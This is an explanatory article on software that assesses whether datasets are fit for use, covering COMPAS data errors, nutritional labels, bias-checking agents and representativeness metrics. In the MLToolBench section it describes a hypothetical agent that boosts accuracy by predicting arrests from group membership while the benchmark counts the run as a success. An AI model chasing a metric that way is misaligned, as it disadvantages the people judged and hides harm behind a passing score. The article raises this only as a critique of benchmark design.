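# Tools that assess whether a dataset is fit for use: how they measure representativeness, bias and correctness

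## What it means for a dataset to be fit for use

A dataset is the collection of examples that a machine-learning model learns from. People who build models often use data that somebody else collected for another purpose, which *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) calls "found data", and they have to decide whether it suits their task. A dataset's fitness for use is how well it serves one stated task, as opposed to how good it is in general. Before a model is built, software can help assess this by counting the records for each group of people, testing whether the recorded outcome is associated with race or sex, and looking for missing or wrong entries.

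The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a real dataset. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Northpointe, now Equivant, developed it, and Broward County in Florida uses it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica tested whether the score treats black and white defendants alike, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters got their data. They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched the scores to the records by name and date of birth.

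One of the resulting files has 7,214 rows and 53 columns, according to *Predicting Crime*, an online case study of the data. Each row is a record, in this case one defendant. Each column is an attribute, such as age, sex, race or the COMPAS score. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment, such as race, sex or age. The COMPAS software does not take race as an input, but Sun, Asudeh and colleagues (2019) point out in *MithraLabel* that this is of limited help because other attributes in the data correlate with race. The label is the value that a model learns to predict for a record. During training, an algorithm goes through the records and adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to the labels.

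Someone chooses the labels in a dataset. ProPublica labeled people by whether they were arrested again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Asudeh and colleagues used a version of the data with 6,889 people, described each person by sex, age band, race and marital status, and derived their label from the number of prior offenses. Neither label records whether a person committed another crime. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) notes that a re-arrest depends partly on where and how the police work.

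The data became famous because it showed that the score's mistakes differed by race. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had put 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants in a higher-risk category. Fairness researchers then adopted the dataset for their own experiments. Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 papers from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 81 uses of it, second only to a census dataset on income. But the reporters had built the dataset to audit a finished score, and it is poorly suited to some later purposes. For instance, it does not clearly record who was in jail while awaiting trial, which researchers need to know to study what would have happened if a judge had released a given defendant.

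### Suited to a purpose, or up to specification

Two rival definitions of quality carried over from industry to data. Joseph Juran defined quality as suitability for a purpose, while Philip Crosby defined it as conformity to stated requirements. The phrase "fit for use" follows Juran's definition. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) quotes Richard Wang and Diane Strong's widely repeated version, "data that are fit for use by data consumers". But a great deal of software uses Crosby's definition, because a program can check conformity as soon as a record arrives, whereas suitability becomes clear only when somebody uses the data.

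*Data Quality Assessments* (Foorthuis, 2026) gives the example of a rule that nobody under 18 may have a driving license. A machine can apply this rule consistently to any number of rows and can reject an invalid entry as a clerk types it. The paper calls such checks "somewhat tautological". If the specification allows only the values A and B, then C is an error by definition, but the check doesn't show whether A and B were the right values to allow.

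A dataset can be fit for one use and unfit for another, as a set of German loan records from the 1970s shows. The popular release, from 1994, came with a code table that said one attribute gave each borrower's marital status and sex. Fabris and colleagues report that the table was later found to be wrong. One code covered both single men and women who were or had been married, so a borrower's sex cannot be recovered. Checking the data against the table would not reveal the error, because every row obeys it. The data are useless for studies that compare men with women, yet researchers kept publishing such studies for years after the correction appeared. The mistake hardly matters for predicting who repays a loan, since the algorithm needs only consistent codes, whatever those codes mean.

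Some requirements don't depend on the task. Foorthuis separates generic requirements, such as valid dates in a date column, from specific ones, such as how fresh the data must be. A monthly delivery may be fine for a business report but useless for a security alert. *The Data Hospital* (2026), a design for software that helps researchers judge their data, makes a similar distinction between "data health", which covers all the available measurements and evidence about a dataset, and "data fitness", which is a selection and interpretation of that evidence for one stated purpose. The paper states that no program can compute fitness as a universal score. A tool that gives a dataset one overall grade therefore leaves out the purpose, which fitness depends on.

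### The same file, two tasks

The statisticians Ron Kenett and Galit Shmueli put that dependence into a formula. Kenett and Shmueli (2014), in *On information quality*, define information quality, or InfoQ, as the potential of a dataset to achieve a specific goal by a given method of analysis:

InfoQ = U(X, f | g)

*Official Statistics Data Integration for Enhanced Information Quality* (Dalla Valle and Kenett, 2015) expresses information quality as U(f(X | g)), where X is the data, f is the method of analysis, g is the goal and the vertical bar means "given". U, for utility, measures how far the analysis gets toward the goal. The choice of U depends on the goal. It is typically the accuracy of the predictions if the goal is prediction, and may be how closely a summary fits the data if the goal is description.

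The COMPAS dataset contains a mistake that makes it unfit for one task but doesn't affect another. Barenstein (2019) explained the mistake in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica's reporters wanted to follow each defendant for two years, but their data on criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so they should have excluded everyone screened after April 1, 2014. Instead, they kept anyone who had two years of follow-up *or* a new arrest within two years. This rule removed people screened after the cutoff who had no new arrest, but kept 998 who did.

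One possible goal is to estimate what share of defendants the police arrest again within two years. In the published file, the share is 3,251 out of 7,214, or 45.1 percent. Without the 998 people who do not belong in the file, it is 2,253 out of 6,216, or 36.2 percent. An error of nine percentage points is large enough to mislead anyone who uses the number to plan jail space or set policy.

The second goal is to find the score's false positive rate, meaning how often COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to someone who then had no new arrest. There are 3,963 people in the file without a new arrest, and 1,282 of them had a higher-risk rating, which comes to about 32 percent. All 998 surplus people had a new arrest. They appear in neither number, so taking them out changes nothing. X is the same in both calculations and f is a simple division in both; only g differs, and with it U. (Other statistics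 fall on one side or the other. Barenstein found that the mistake distorts the share of high-risk defendants who go on to a new arrest, but barely touches the score's overall accuracy.)

This is also why it makes little sense to ask whether the two-year file is "good data". An average of its performance over the two tasks would be wrong for both.

### Profiling, exploration and assessment

Whether a tool would have caught the 998 depends on the kind of tool. Sun and colleagues distinguish two older approaches from that of their own research tool, MithraLabel, which summarizes a dataset in a "nutritional label".

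Data profiling computes the same set of statistics whatever the data will be used for, including the number of records and attributes, the number of distinct values in each attribute, and the amount of missing data. A profiler run on the two-year file could show that the latest screening date is December 31, 2014. By itself, that date is expected, because the reporters had asked for scores through the end of 2014.

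In data exploration, the user looks for patterns with software that draws plots or answers queries. Barenstein found the mistake this way. He plotted the number of defendants by week of screening, then split the plot into people with and without a new arrest. One group stops abruptly at April 1, 2014, while the other continues to December. Exploration always relies on the user to think of steps like splitting the plot. It also turns up oddities that may mean nothing. The same plots show a deep dip in June and July 2013 that he could not explain and that seems to come from the county's own data. Foorthuis warns that an unusual pattern may be an error or may reflect something unusual in the world, and that only someone who knows the subject can tell which.

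Task-specific assessment starts from the intended use. If the task is to predict a new arrest within two years, every person in the file needs two years of follow-up. A simple test for this would flag 998 records. The same test would be pointless if the task were to describe who passed through the county's pretrial screening in 2014.

In practice, the boundaries are less clear. Foorthuis classes automatic profiling as exploration, since both can begin without an agreed standard for the data, and notes that a discovery made while exploring often becomes a rule that software then applies. Assessment has a weakness in that somebody has to think of a condition before it can be checked. The two-year file had been public for about three years, and was heavily used, before Barenstein wrote about this problem, which as far as he knew nobody had pointed out.

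### Three properties that can fail separately

Sun and colleagues built their tool around three properties that matter for most tasks involving people.

Representativeness is how closely the shares of groups in a dataset match those in the reference population, the people or cases the model will serve. Even when the shares match, a small group can have too few records for a model to learn from. The COMPAS data, for example, contain only two widowed Hispanic people.

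A dataset is biased if some groups appear in it more often than others, or if group membership is associated with the label. In the COMPAS data, the number of prior arrests helps predict a new arrest, but it also tends to be higher for African Americans, partly because of how the police work.

Correctness means that records meet the stated conditions and that their values and labels are true. ProPublica checked 400 randomly chosen cases and found that in 3.75 percent of them a person's score was matched to the wrong criminal record, usually because of a misspelled name or a wrong date of birth.

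A dataset can pass on any two of representativeness, bias and correctness and fail on the third. Suppose a model will serve a population split equally between groups A and B, and we have three invented datasets of 100 people each. In this example, bias means that the label "new arrest" is more common in one group than in the other.

| Dataset | People in A and B | "New arrest" in A | "New arrest" in B | False labels | Fails on |
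|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 and 10 | 36 of 90 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 | Representativeness |
| 2 | 50 and 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0 | Bias |
| 3 | 50 and 50 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 | Correctness |

The third dataset is the hardest for a tool to assess. In each group, five people with a new arrest are labeled "none", and five without one are labeled "new arrest". These errors cancel out and leave every count correct, so someone has to check the labels against the court records to find them.

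The second dataset has correct labels and the right mix of people, so the gap between the groups exists in the arrests themselves, and a faithful sample has to reproduce it. Removing the gap would mean changing the labels or which people are included. Whether to do so again depends on the task. A report on arrests in the county should include the gap, but a model that advises judges may reproduce it in its advice and disadvantage people who have done nothing to deserve it.

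All of these checks examine the data, X, and at most also the goal, g, if the user has stated it. They run before the model is trained, so they cannot measure U, the quantity of interest. The COMPAS reporters could measure unequal errors directly because they had a finished score and two years of later arrests to compare it with. A tool that inspects a dataset before training has neither. How much can such a check reveal about the harm a model does afterward?

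## How tools choose which checks to run for a given task

A tool that assesses data for a stated task has to pick a handful of checks, because nobody would read the results of every possible one. ProPublica's two-year file, for example, has 53 columns, which make 1,378 pairs and 23,426 sets of three, and a tool could compute several statistics for each. The tool will miss any problem that only the checks it didn't run would show.

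### MithraLabel's eleven widgets

Sun and colleagues built MithraLabel as a web application. The user uploads a dataset and picks one of four kinds of task: ranking, classification, prediction or clustering (sorting records into groups of similar ones). The user then specifies the label and the protected attributes, and can limit the analysis to some of the columns or records, such as people aged 20 to 70. The software returns a nutritional label made up of "widgets", small panels that each show the result of one check. The user can select the widgets by hand, or specify how many to show and let the software choose them, and can add or remove widgets afterward.

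In the paper's example, the dataset is COMPAS, the task is ranking, and the protected attributes are race and sex. The resulting nutritional label has three of MithraLabel's eleven widgets. Sun and colleagues assign each widget to one or two of their three properties.

| Widget | What it shows | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely an attribute rises and falls with the label or a protected attribute | Bias |
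| Functional dependencies | Whether the value of one attribute fixes the value of another | Bias |
| Association rules | "If this, then that" regularities among the values | Bias |
| Maximal uncovered patterns | Combinations of values with too few records, though every more general version has enough | Representativeness |
| General information | Numbers of records and attributes, and of distinct values in each attribute | Correctness |
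| Value distributions | How often each value occurs in a column | Bias, correctness |
| Summary sketch | A small table of typical records and attributes | Correctness |
| Missing values | The share of empty cells, and the rows and columns with the most | Correctness |
| Outliers | Records far from the rest | Correctness |
| Demographic parity | Attributes whose top values are most and least evenly spread over protected groups | Bias |
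| Diversity | Attributes with the widest mix of demographic groups | Representativeness, bias |

Two of the widgets each help assess two properties. Value distributions are one example, since a chart of ages can show both that young defendants dominate the data and that one defendant's age is recorded as 200.

The other assignments are looser than the table suggests. For example, the two-year file contains 998 surplus people. If the software sorted screening dates into bands, an association-rule widget could report that everyone screened after April 1, 2014 had a new arrest. The table lists that widget under bias, but the surplus is a correctness problem. The correctness widgets also cover less than the word implies. Sun and colleagues count a record as correct if it meets the requirements of the method of analysis, such as having no missing training label, and none of the five widgets tests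 whether a label is true.

### Fitting the checks into a limited space

Why not show all eleven? Sun and colleagues answer that users have short attention spans, and they turn the choice into an optimization problem, the widget selection problem. Each widget w takes up some space in the nutritional label, which is its cost c(w). A set of widgets S gives the user some amount of information, which is its profit P(S). The best nutritional label for a task is the set that solves

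maximize P(S), where the costs c(w) of the widgets in S add up to no more than the budget B

Two widgets can show the user the same information, so the profit of a set can be less than the sum of its widgets' profits. Suppose there is room for two widgets, and that correlation alone is worth 5 points, functional dependencies 4 and missing values 3. Correlation and functional dependencies have the highest sum, 9. But if 3 of those points count the same information twice, the pair is worth only 6. Correlation and missing values don't overlap, so that pair is worth the full 8.

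Sun and colleagues state that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of widgets grows. They base their argument on the quadratic knapsack problem, a well-known hard problem in which an item's value depends on what else is in the bag. They add that no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed fraction of the best one unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

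With eleven widgets the difficulty is mostly theoretical. There are 2,048 possible sets, and a laptop could compare them all in an instant. What the laptop would lack is the profits, since nobody has measured how much a count of missing values tells a user about a dataset's fitness for clustering. The demonstration version of MithraLabel makes the problem simpler by assuming that all widgets cost the same and that none overlap. The solution is then to take the k widgets with the highest individual profits, where the user sets k. (In the example above, with k = 2, this rule picks the redundant pair.)

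MithraLabel bases each widget's profit on the behavior of earlier users. It keeps a table with a row for each widget and a column for each kind of task, and every cell starts at zero. Whenever a user builds or adjusts a nutritional label by hand, the software divides one point equally among that label's widgets, so each of k widgets gains 1/k.

Suppose the first user has a prediction task and chooses four widgets: missing values, correlation, value distributions and general information. Each gains 1/4, or 0.25. A second user with the same kind of task chooses only missing values and outliers, so each gains 1/2, or 0.5. Missing values now has 0.75, outliers 0.5 and correlation 0.25. Outliers ranks above correlation, although only one user chose each, because Sun and colleagues reason that a widget matters less when a user chooses it along with many others.

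A third user asks for two widgets and gets missing values and outliers, but isn't interested in outliers and replaces it with association rules. The adjusted nutritional label counts as a new choice, so association rules rises from 0 to 0.5. Missing values also rises, from 0.75 to 1.25, although the user only left it in place. A widget that is popular early can build up a lead this way.

### Why popularity is a poor guide to harm

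The method assumes, as Sun and colleagues state, that most data scientists behave rationally and will therefore select the more informative widgets more often. This is plausible for problems that users meet often and can recognize. Missing values, for example, make many programs crash, so people learn to look for them.

It is much less plausible for harm. The profit table records what users chose, but not how their models later affected people. Suppose that out of 1,000 prediction tasks, missing values cause problems in 600, and in ten an association rule would have revealed a pattern that later harms people. Users who choose sensibly from their own experience will favor the missing-values widget. Association rules will stay near the bottom of the table, so the software will seldom propose them, and the users on those ten tasks will probably never find out what they missed. Adding more users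 won't correct this, because the table never records evidence that the check was valuable.

The columns of the table are also very broad, because MithraLabel distinguishes only four kinds of task. "Prediction" covers both a model that advises judges on bail and a model that forecasts ice cream sales, so a user who asks for four widgets gets the same four in both cases. No widget checks whether everyone was followed for two years, which was the condition that mattered for the two-year file.

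The table started empty and couldn't be used to rank anything, so Sun and colleagues had graduate students in their own lab make the first choices. Because these students work on data ethics, they may well have picked bias checks more often than a typical user would. That could be an advantage, but the early recommendations reflect one lab's habits. Sun and colleagues demonstrate the software on COMPAS and on a ranking of computer science departments, but they report no trial of whether using MithraLabel helps people pick better data.

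### The Dataset Nutrition Label

A year before MithraLabel, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) at MIT and Harvard proposed a nutritional label that relies far more on human judgment. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* describes a prototype with seven modules. People write some of them, such as the account of where the data came from and the description of each column. Software can produce others, such as simple statistics and plots of two columns against each other. One module compares the dataset with outside data that the label's makers trust, such as a census. Only basic facts about the file are compulsory, and the label's makers choose which other modules to include.

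This first version was the same for every reader. Data scientists told the designers that this was a mistake, because they usually come to a dataset with a purpose in mind and want to know about the problems that affect that purpose. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a version in which the reader selects an intended use and then a type of prediction, and sees the alerts written for that combination. An alert's color indicates whether there is a known remedy. The designers also replaced most of the computed statistics with written answers. They conceded that a label's makers may fail to foresee a use and the harms that go with it.

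The current version is the third, which the Data Nutrition Project, the nonprofit behind it, dates to 2022. It covers intended and known uses, cleaning, ethical reviews, the groups of people in the data, and a list of risks. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project*, a web page about the work, describes a layout with one panel that matches uses to the dataset and another for "inference risks", the ways conclusions from the data could go wrong.

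Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label*, describe the work needed to make a label for SLICE-3D, a dataset of more than 400,000 small images of skin lesions from seven dermatology centers, cropped from whole-body photographs. They answered about 60 standard questions, using the dataset's published description and correspondence with the people who assembled it. Two dermatologists with experience in AI then reviewed the draft, and the team revised it until they had dealt with every comment. The label marks each risk green for safe, yellow for risky or gray for unknown.

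The result warns that the dataset contains far fewer malignant lesions than benign ones, that it leaves out rare diagnoses such as Merkel cell carcinoma, and that nobody recorded the patients' skin tone. It advises against using a model trained on these images for people with darker skin. MithraLabel could have found the imbalance between malignant and benign lesions by counting, but not the missing skin tones, because its widgets analyze only the columns a dataset has. A person working through a list of questions notices the gap because one of the questions is about it. Writing by hand therefore has an advantage in finding harms to groups that the data don't identify.

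Li, Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the process needs experts who may not be available, and that different people might judge the same dataset differently. *Patterns Count-Based Labels for Datasets* (2020) had already criticized nutritional labels because people wrote the content by hand, or at most hoped to automate more than the simplest parts. This criticism is fair to the Dataset Nutrition Label but less fair to MithraLabel, whose widgets are all computed. The Data Nutrition Project now plans to add more automation and statistics, so the two designs may become more similar. As of late 2025, Li, Taylor and colleagues call the effect of the Dataset Nutrition Label on which datasets people choose, and on how well their models perform, "underexplored", and MithraLabel has the same gap in its evidence.

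### Rating attribute combinations with SliceLens

Software can also score the possible checks on the dataset at hand, without relying on past users or a questionnaire. *SliceLens* (Kerrigan and Bertini, 2023) does this for tabular data. The user selects some attributes, such as age and sex. SliceLens divides each into bins and shows how the labels are distributed in every subset that the bins create, such as women in their thirties. To help the user decide where to look, it rates each attribute they could add next, and it can also rank whole combinations of attributes. The user chooses what the rating measures, such as label purity, which is high when nearly everyone in a subset has the same label.

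This might have worked very well on the two-year file. If the software grouped screening dates by month, each group from May to December 2014 would contain only people with a new arrest, so a purity rating should place the screening date near the top of the list. That would have given users a reason to look at the dates even if they didn't already suspect a problem.

But purity also arises by chance in small groups. When 45 percent of people have a new arrest, two people picked at random have the same label about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505). Unless the rating accounts for size, the tool will keep suggesting subsets like the two widowed Hispanic people in the COMPAS data. This rating also can't identify a missing group, because an empty subset has no labels. Users who rely on ratings to choose checks therefore still have to know which rating suits which concern.

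### Letting a language model choose

More recent tools let an agent choose the checks. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the output and decide what to do next. *BIASINSPECTOR* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses two agents to check tabular data for bias. The user types a question in plain language, such as whether a patient's type of insurance influences the care they receive. The Primary Agent clarifies the question with the user, draws up a plan and runs the tools. The Advisor Agent reviews the plan and the results, points out oversights and recommends other tools. The user then gets a written report with charts and a verdict on how severe the bias is.

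BiasInspector has 46 tools. Seven load and clean the data, 25 measure bias, nine draw charts, and five handle other tasks, such as saving the report. There are five bias measures for each of five situations, such as a single column of categories or a pair of numerical columns. The agents can also consult a library of 100 methods from published research and write the code for a method that isn't among the tools.

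To test the system, Li, Ma and colleagues wrote 100 tasks about five public datasets, including COMPAS and the German loan records. In 37 tasks the question is whether one attribute is unevenly distributed, and in 39 it is whether two attributes are associated. The other 24 are deliberately vague, and the agent has to work out what the user means. For each task the agent gives a level of bias from 1 (most balanced) to 5 (most biased), and the benchmark scores it against a reference level:

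similarity = 1 − |agent's level − reference level| / 4

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model, the two agents averaged 77.5 percent, which the paper describes as an accuracy of up to 78 percent. This means their answers were off by an average of 0.9 of a level on a five-level scale, not that they got 78 percent of the tasks right. An agent without any tools for measuring bias scored 60.6 percent, or about 1.6 levels off. Poor answers can still score fairly high. An agent that always answered "3" would score at least 50 percent on every task, and would average 70 percent if the reference levels were spread evenly from 1 to 5. The Advisor Agent added just one point to the overall score. It added eight points on questions about an association, but the Primary Agent did better alone on the other two kinds of task.

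The reference level is a bigger problem than the scoring. For each task, the benchmark applies five formulas, converts each result to a level, and takes the highest as the truth, assuming it comes from the most sensitive measurement. If the five readings are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5, the "true" level is 5. An agent that reports level 2, as three of the five formulas do, scores 25 percent. Li, Ma and colleagues checked on invented data that their formulas give higher levels to more lopsided data, so the levels are consistent, but an agent can still score well only by agreeing with the formulas.

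An agent that agrees with the formulas hasn't necessarily detected harm. One method in the library divides the size of the largest group by the size of the smallest and labels a ratio above 10 as significant bias. A dataset of 95 men and 5 women has a ratio of 19, so it gets that label even if it describes a prison where 95 percent of the inmates are men and the model will be used only in that prison. The COMPAS file in the benchmark has 60,843 rows of scores but no column for later arrests, so no agent could use it to discover the unequal error rates that made the data famous. Another 20 tasks use the German loan records, whose codes don't distinguish men from women. If any of those tasks concern sex, the formulas will still return a definite bias level.

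*DCA-Bench* (2024) uses a measure closer to what users care about. It tests whether agents can find quality problems like those common in widely used datasets, such as inaccurate labels, incomplete documentation and ethical concerns. Without hints, the best agent found about 30 percent of them. The models in both tests are old, and current ones would presumably do better, but a better model can't fix a reference level that is unrelated to harm. There is little other evidence. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) surveyed the tests of AI systems in data science and found that most concern tasks with a fixed goal, such as building a model to predict a given column. Few concern open-ended exploration, which is how Barenstein discovered the error in the two-year file.

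### Do agents use the checks they have?

*MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) directly tested whether agents benefit from a large set of checks. The agents had to improve a machine-learning program within 50 steps or an hour. They could use 67 diagnostic tools for inspecting data (missing values, label balance), checking code or judging whether an experiment had worked.

Yu and colleagues avoided the circularity of MithraLabel's profit table when choosing the tools. They studied failed attempts, worked out what information the agent had lacked, and wrote a tool to supply it. They then reran the same task with the tool and kept it only if it helped resolve the failure.

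The following table gives the percentage of successful runs, out of 250 for each entry, on new tasks similar to those used for training.

| Model | Without the diagnostic tools | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.2 | 61.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.8 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 57.2 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 45.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B after training in tool use | 51.2 | 69.2 |

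Four of the five untrained models did worse with the tools than without them. The drops are small (Gemini's is ten runs out of 250) and some may be chance, but there is no sign of the benefit one might expect from 67 useful checks. The tools did help Gemini when Yu and colleagues gave it hints drawn from a known solution. With those hints, it succeeded in 68.4 percent of runs without the tools and 74.4 percent with them. The untrained agents therefore seem to have had trouble deciding which checks to run and what to do about the results.

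Training helped a great deal with both. The Qwen model first learned from examples in which Gemini, with hints, had used the tools well. It then practiced on 80 tasks and received a reward for success. Because a final success doesn't show which earlier checks contributed to it, Yu and colleagues added a smaller reward for each tool call. For each word in the call, they divided its probability when the model could see a summary of a correct solution by its probability without the summary. The score is the average logarithm of these ratios. If the summary doubles every word's probability, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the summary makes the call less probable, the score is negative. The success rate was 69.2 percent with this extra reward and 48 percent with only the reward for the final result.

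The trained agent also used the checks' results. Its success rate fell by 14.8 points when Yu and colleagues hid the information that the tools returned, but by less than one point when they reworded it.

This is good evidence that a language model can learn to choose checks for a task, and much better than the evidence for MithraLabel or BiasInspector. However, a run counts as a success if the new model beats the original by more than 10 percent on the task's measure, such as accuracy, and that goal can conflict with preventing harm. In the invented dataset with correct labels and a gap between the groups, 30 of the 50 people in group A had a new arrest, against 10 of the 50 in group B. A model that ignores group membership is most accurate when it predicts no new arrest for everybody, which is correct for 60 of the 100 people. Predicting a new arrest for everyone in A and nobody in B is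 correct for 70. An agent whose check found the association between group and arrest could use it to make that change, and the benchmark would count the run as a success.

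## Representativeness as resemblance to a population

Representativeness is the easiest of the three properties to quantify. A tool compares each group's share of the dataset with its share of the reference population, using a formula to measure how far apart the two sets of shares are. The formula is simple, but getting the shares right is much harder because the dataset seldom contains all the information required.

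### Measuring the distance

A common choice of formula is total variation distance, or TVD:

TVD = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p is a group's share of the dataset, q is its share of the population, and the bars mean that minus signs are ignored. Suppose the population is 50 percent group A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C, while the dataset is 70 percent A, 20 percent B and 10 percent C. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4, so the distance is half of that, 0.2. The formula halves the sum because it counts the mismatch twice, once as A's surplus and once as the shortfall in B and C. Replacing the surplus A records, which are 20 percent of the dataset, with equal numbers of B and C records would make the dataset match the population. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the dataset and the population have no groups in common.

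(Amazon's SageMaker Clarify has a metric with the same name and a different purpose. AWS's *Total Variation Distance (TVD)* describes it as a comparison of the outcomes of two groups, such as how many applicants from each a college accepts, waitlists or rejects.)

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, convert the distance into a score:

GRI = 1 − TVD

The example dataset scores 0.8. Hadfield and Konya designed the index for surveys meant to represent the world, but they also recommend it for training data. Their software includes three benchmarks that divide the world's population into groups. One uses United Nations figures for 2023 and has 2,699 groups by country, sex and age. Another uses Pew Research Center figures for 2010 and has 1,607 groups by country and religion. The third uses UN figures for 2018 and has 449 groups by country and urban or rural residence.

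A small sample can't match that many groups, however well somebody picks it. Take the population of 50, 30 and 20 percent again, and a sample of two people. The best possible sample has one person from A and one from B, which makes the shares 50, 50 and 0 and the score 0.8. Hadfield and Konya simulated well-allocated samples of the world to estimate the equivalent ceiling for country, sex and age. It is 0.43 for 100 people, 0.79 for 1,000 and 0.87 for 2,000. (The simulation fills the smallest groups at random and averages the results, so an ideal sample could do somewhat better.)

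They then scored seven waves of Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI that reaches roughly 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries each time. The scores averaged 0.99 for sex, 0.83 for continent, 0.60 for country, and 0.34 for country, sex and age combined, which is about 43 percent of the ceiling. On Hadfield and Konya's scale, anything above 0.8 is "excellent" and anything below 0.4 is "poor", so the same survey is excellent by sex or continent and poor by the combined groups. Dividing the groups more finely can never raise the score, because one country's surplus can offset another's shortfall in a continent's total but not when the countries are counted separately. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which groups were used, and anyone who wants a dataset to look good can report only the scores for broad groups.

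### What a mismatch costs

An analyst who knows the population shares can correct a mismatch by weighting, which means counting each record q/p times. In the example, each record from C counts twice and each record from A counts about 0.71 times. The price is precision, since a few people now stand in for many. Survey statisticians call the price the design effect:

design effect = q₁²/p₁ + q₂²/p₂ + …

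In the example, the design effect is 0.25/0.7 + 0.09/0.2 + 0.04/0.1, or about 1.21. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, so 1,000 records provide about as much information as 828 from a perfectly proportioned sample. If the dataset were instead 49 percent A, 50 percent B and 1 percent C, the total variation distance would still be 0.2, but the design effect would be 4.69 and the effective sample size only 213. TVD counts a surplus and a shortfall of the same size equally, although a shortfall in a small group reduces the effective sample size far more. If C were missing altogether, weighting could not correct for its absence.

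Hadfield and Konya recommend reporting both numbers, and their results show why. The scores below are for country, sex and age.

| Survey | People per wave | Countries | Score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues | 1,075 | 59 | 0.34 | 189 |
| World Values Survey | 57,600 | 40 | 0.20 | 5,695 |
| Afrobarometer | 53,444 | 39 | 0.53 | 16,152 |
| Latinobarómetro | 19,200 | 17 | 0.48 | 5,666 |

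The World Values Survey has the lowest score because it covers fewer countries than Global Dialogues, but it is much more informative within those countries. For the two regional surveys, the benchmark includes only the countries they cover. Even so, Afrobarometer, with more than 53,000 interviews, gets just over half the score of a perfect match. This is probably partly because such surveys interview similar numbers of people in large and small countries, which is sensible for comparing countries but a flaw when describing the average African.

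### Evenness is a different question

Many tools leave the population out and measure evenness, or how close the groups are to equal size. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, collected the available measures, several of which come from ecology, where biologists use them to describe the mix of species in a habitat. Richness is the number of groups present. Dominance can be the share of the largest group. The effective number of groups combines richness and evenness:

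effective number = exp(entropy), where entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy measures how hard it is to guess which group a randomly chosen record belongs to. Its exponential is the number of equal-sized groups that would have the same entropy. For two groups of equal size, entropy is ln 2 and its exponential is 2. For a dataset split 90/10, entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.325, and its exponential is 1.38. The dataset is therefore as diverse as one with 1.38 equal groups, out of a possible 2.

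A dataset split 90/10 exactly matches a reference population with the same split, so the total variation distance between them is 0, even though the dataset's evenness score is low. A 50/50 dataset would get the full evenness score of 2, but its total variation distance from that population would be 0.4.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues deliberately leave out the wider population. Developers mostly train a model on one dataset or a few, so these researchers care more about what that dataset contains than about the population it came from. This is reasonable if the model is meant to learn about every group, though experiments are needed to show whether evenly balanced data produces fair models. Hadfield and Konya offer a compromise, a second index that sets each group's target share in proportion to the square root of its population share. For a 90/10 population, the square roots are in the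 ratio 3 to 1, so the target is 75/25.

Tools often present evenness under other names. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation of a software library for checking image datasets, describes a "Diversity" score that measures how evenly the images are spread over, for example, weather conditions or locations. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the user can choose between two formulas. For a 90/10 split, the default formula gives 0.22 and the alternative, which uses entropy, gives 0.47. Neither formula compares the dataset with a population. DataEval separately defines "representative" as matching the conditions in which the model will be used, and relies on the user's knowledge to judge whether a dataset does so.

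Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox measures what it calls "balance". It uses the same formula as before, total variation distance, but compares the data with a uniform distribution, in which every group is the same size. *Data Balance Analysis using the Adult Census Income dataset*, one of the toolbox's examples, reports a distance of 0.654 for race. The data has five racial categories, so the uniform share is 20 percent, but 85.4 percent of the people are white. That surplus of 65.4 points is the whole distance. It doesn't measure how badly the data represents Americans, since most Americans were white when the Census Bureau collected the data.

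MithraLabel's diversity widget, which its designers list under representativeness, likewise checks for a wide mix of groups, which may not match the mix in the population. By contrast, the "Diversity Score" in Hadfield and Konya's own software is the fraction of groups with at least one respondent, counting only groups large enough that a proportional sample would include someone from them.

### Why a bigger sample doesn't fix a skewed one

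Even a dataset with millions of records can be unrepresentative. In 2021, two very large surveys in the United States overestimated COVID-19 vaccination. The Delphi-Facebook survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University, collected about 250,000 responses a week. According to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021), it estimated vaccine uptake at 70 percent at the end of May, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported 53 percent. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 responses at a time, and its estimate was 14 points too high.

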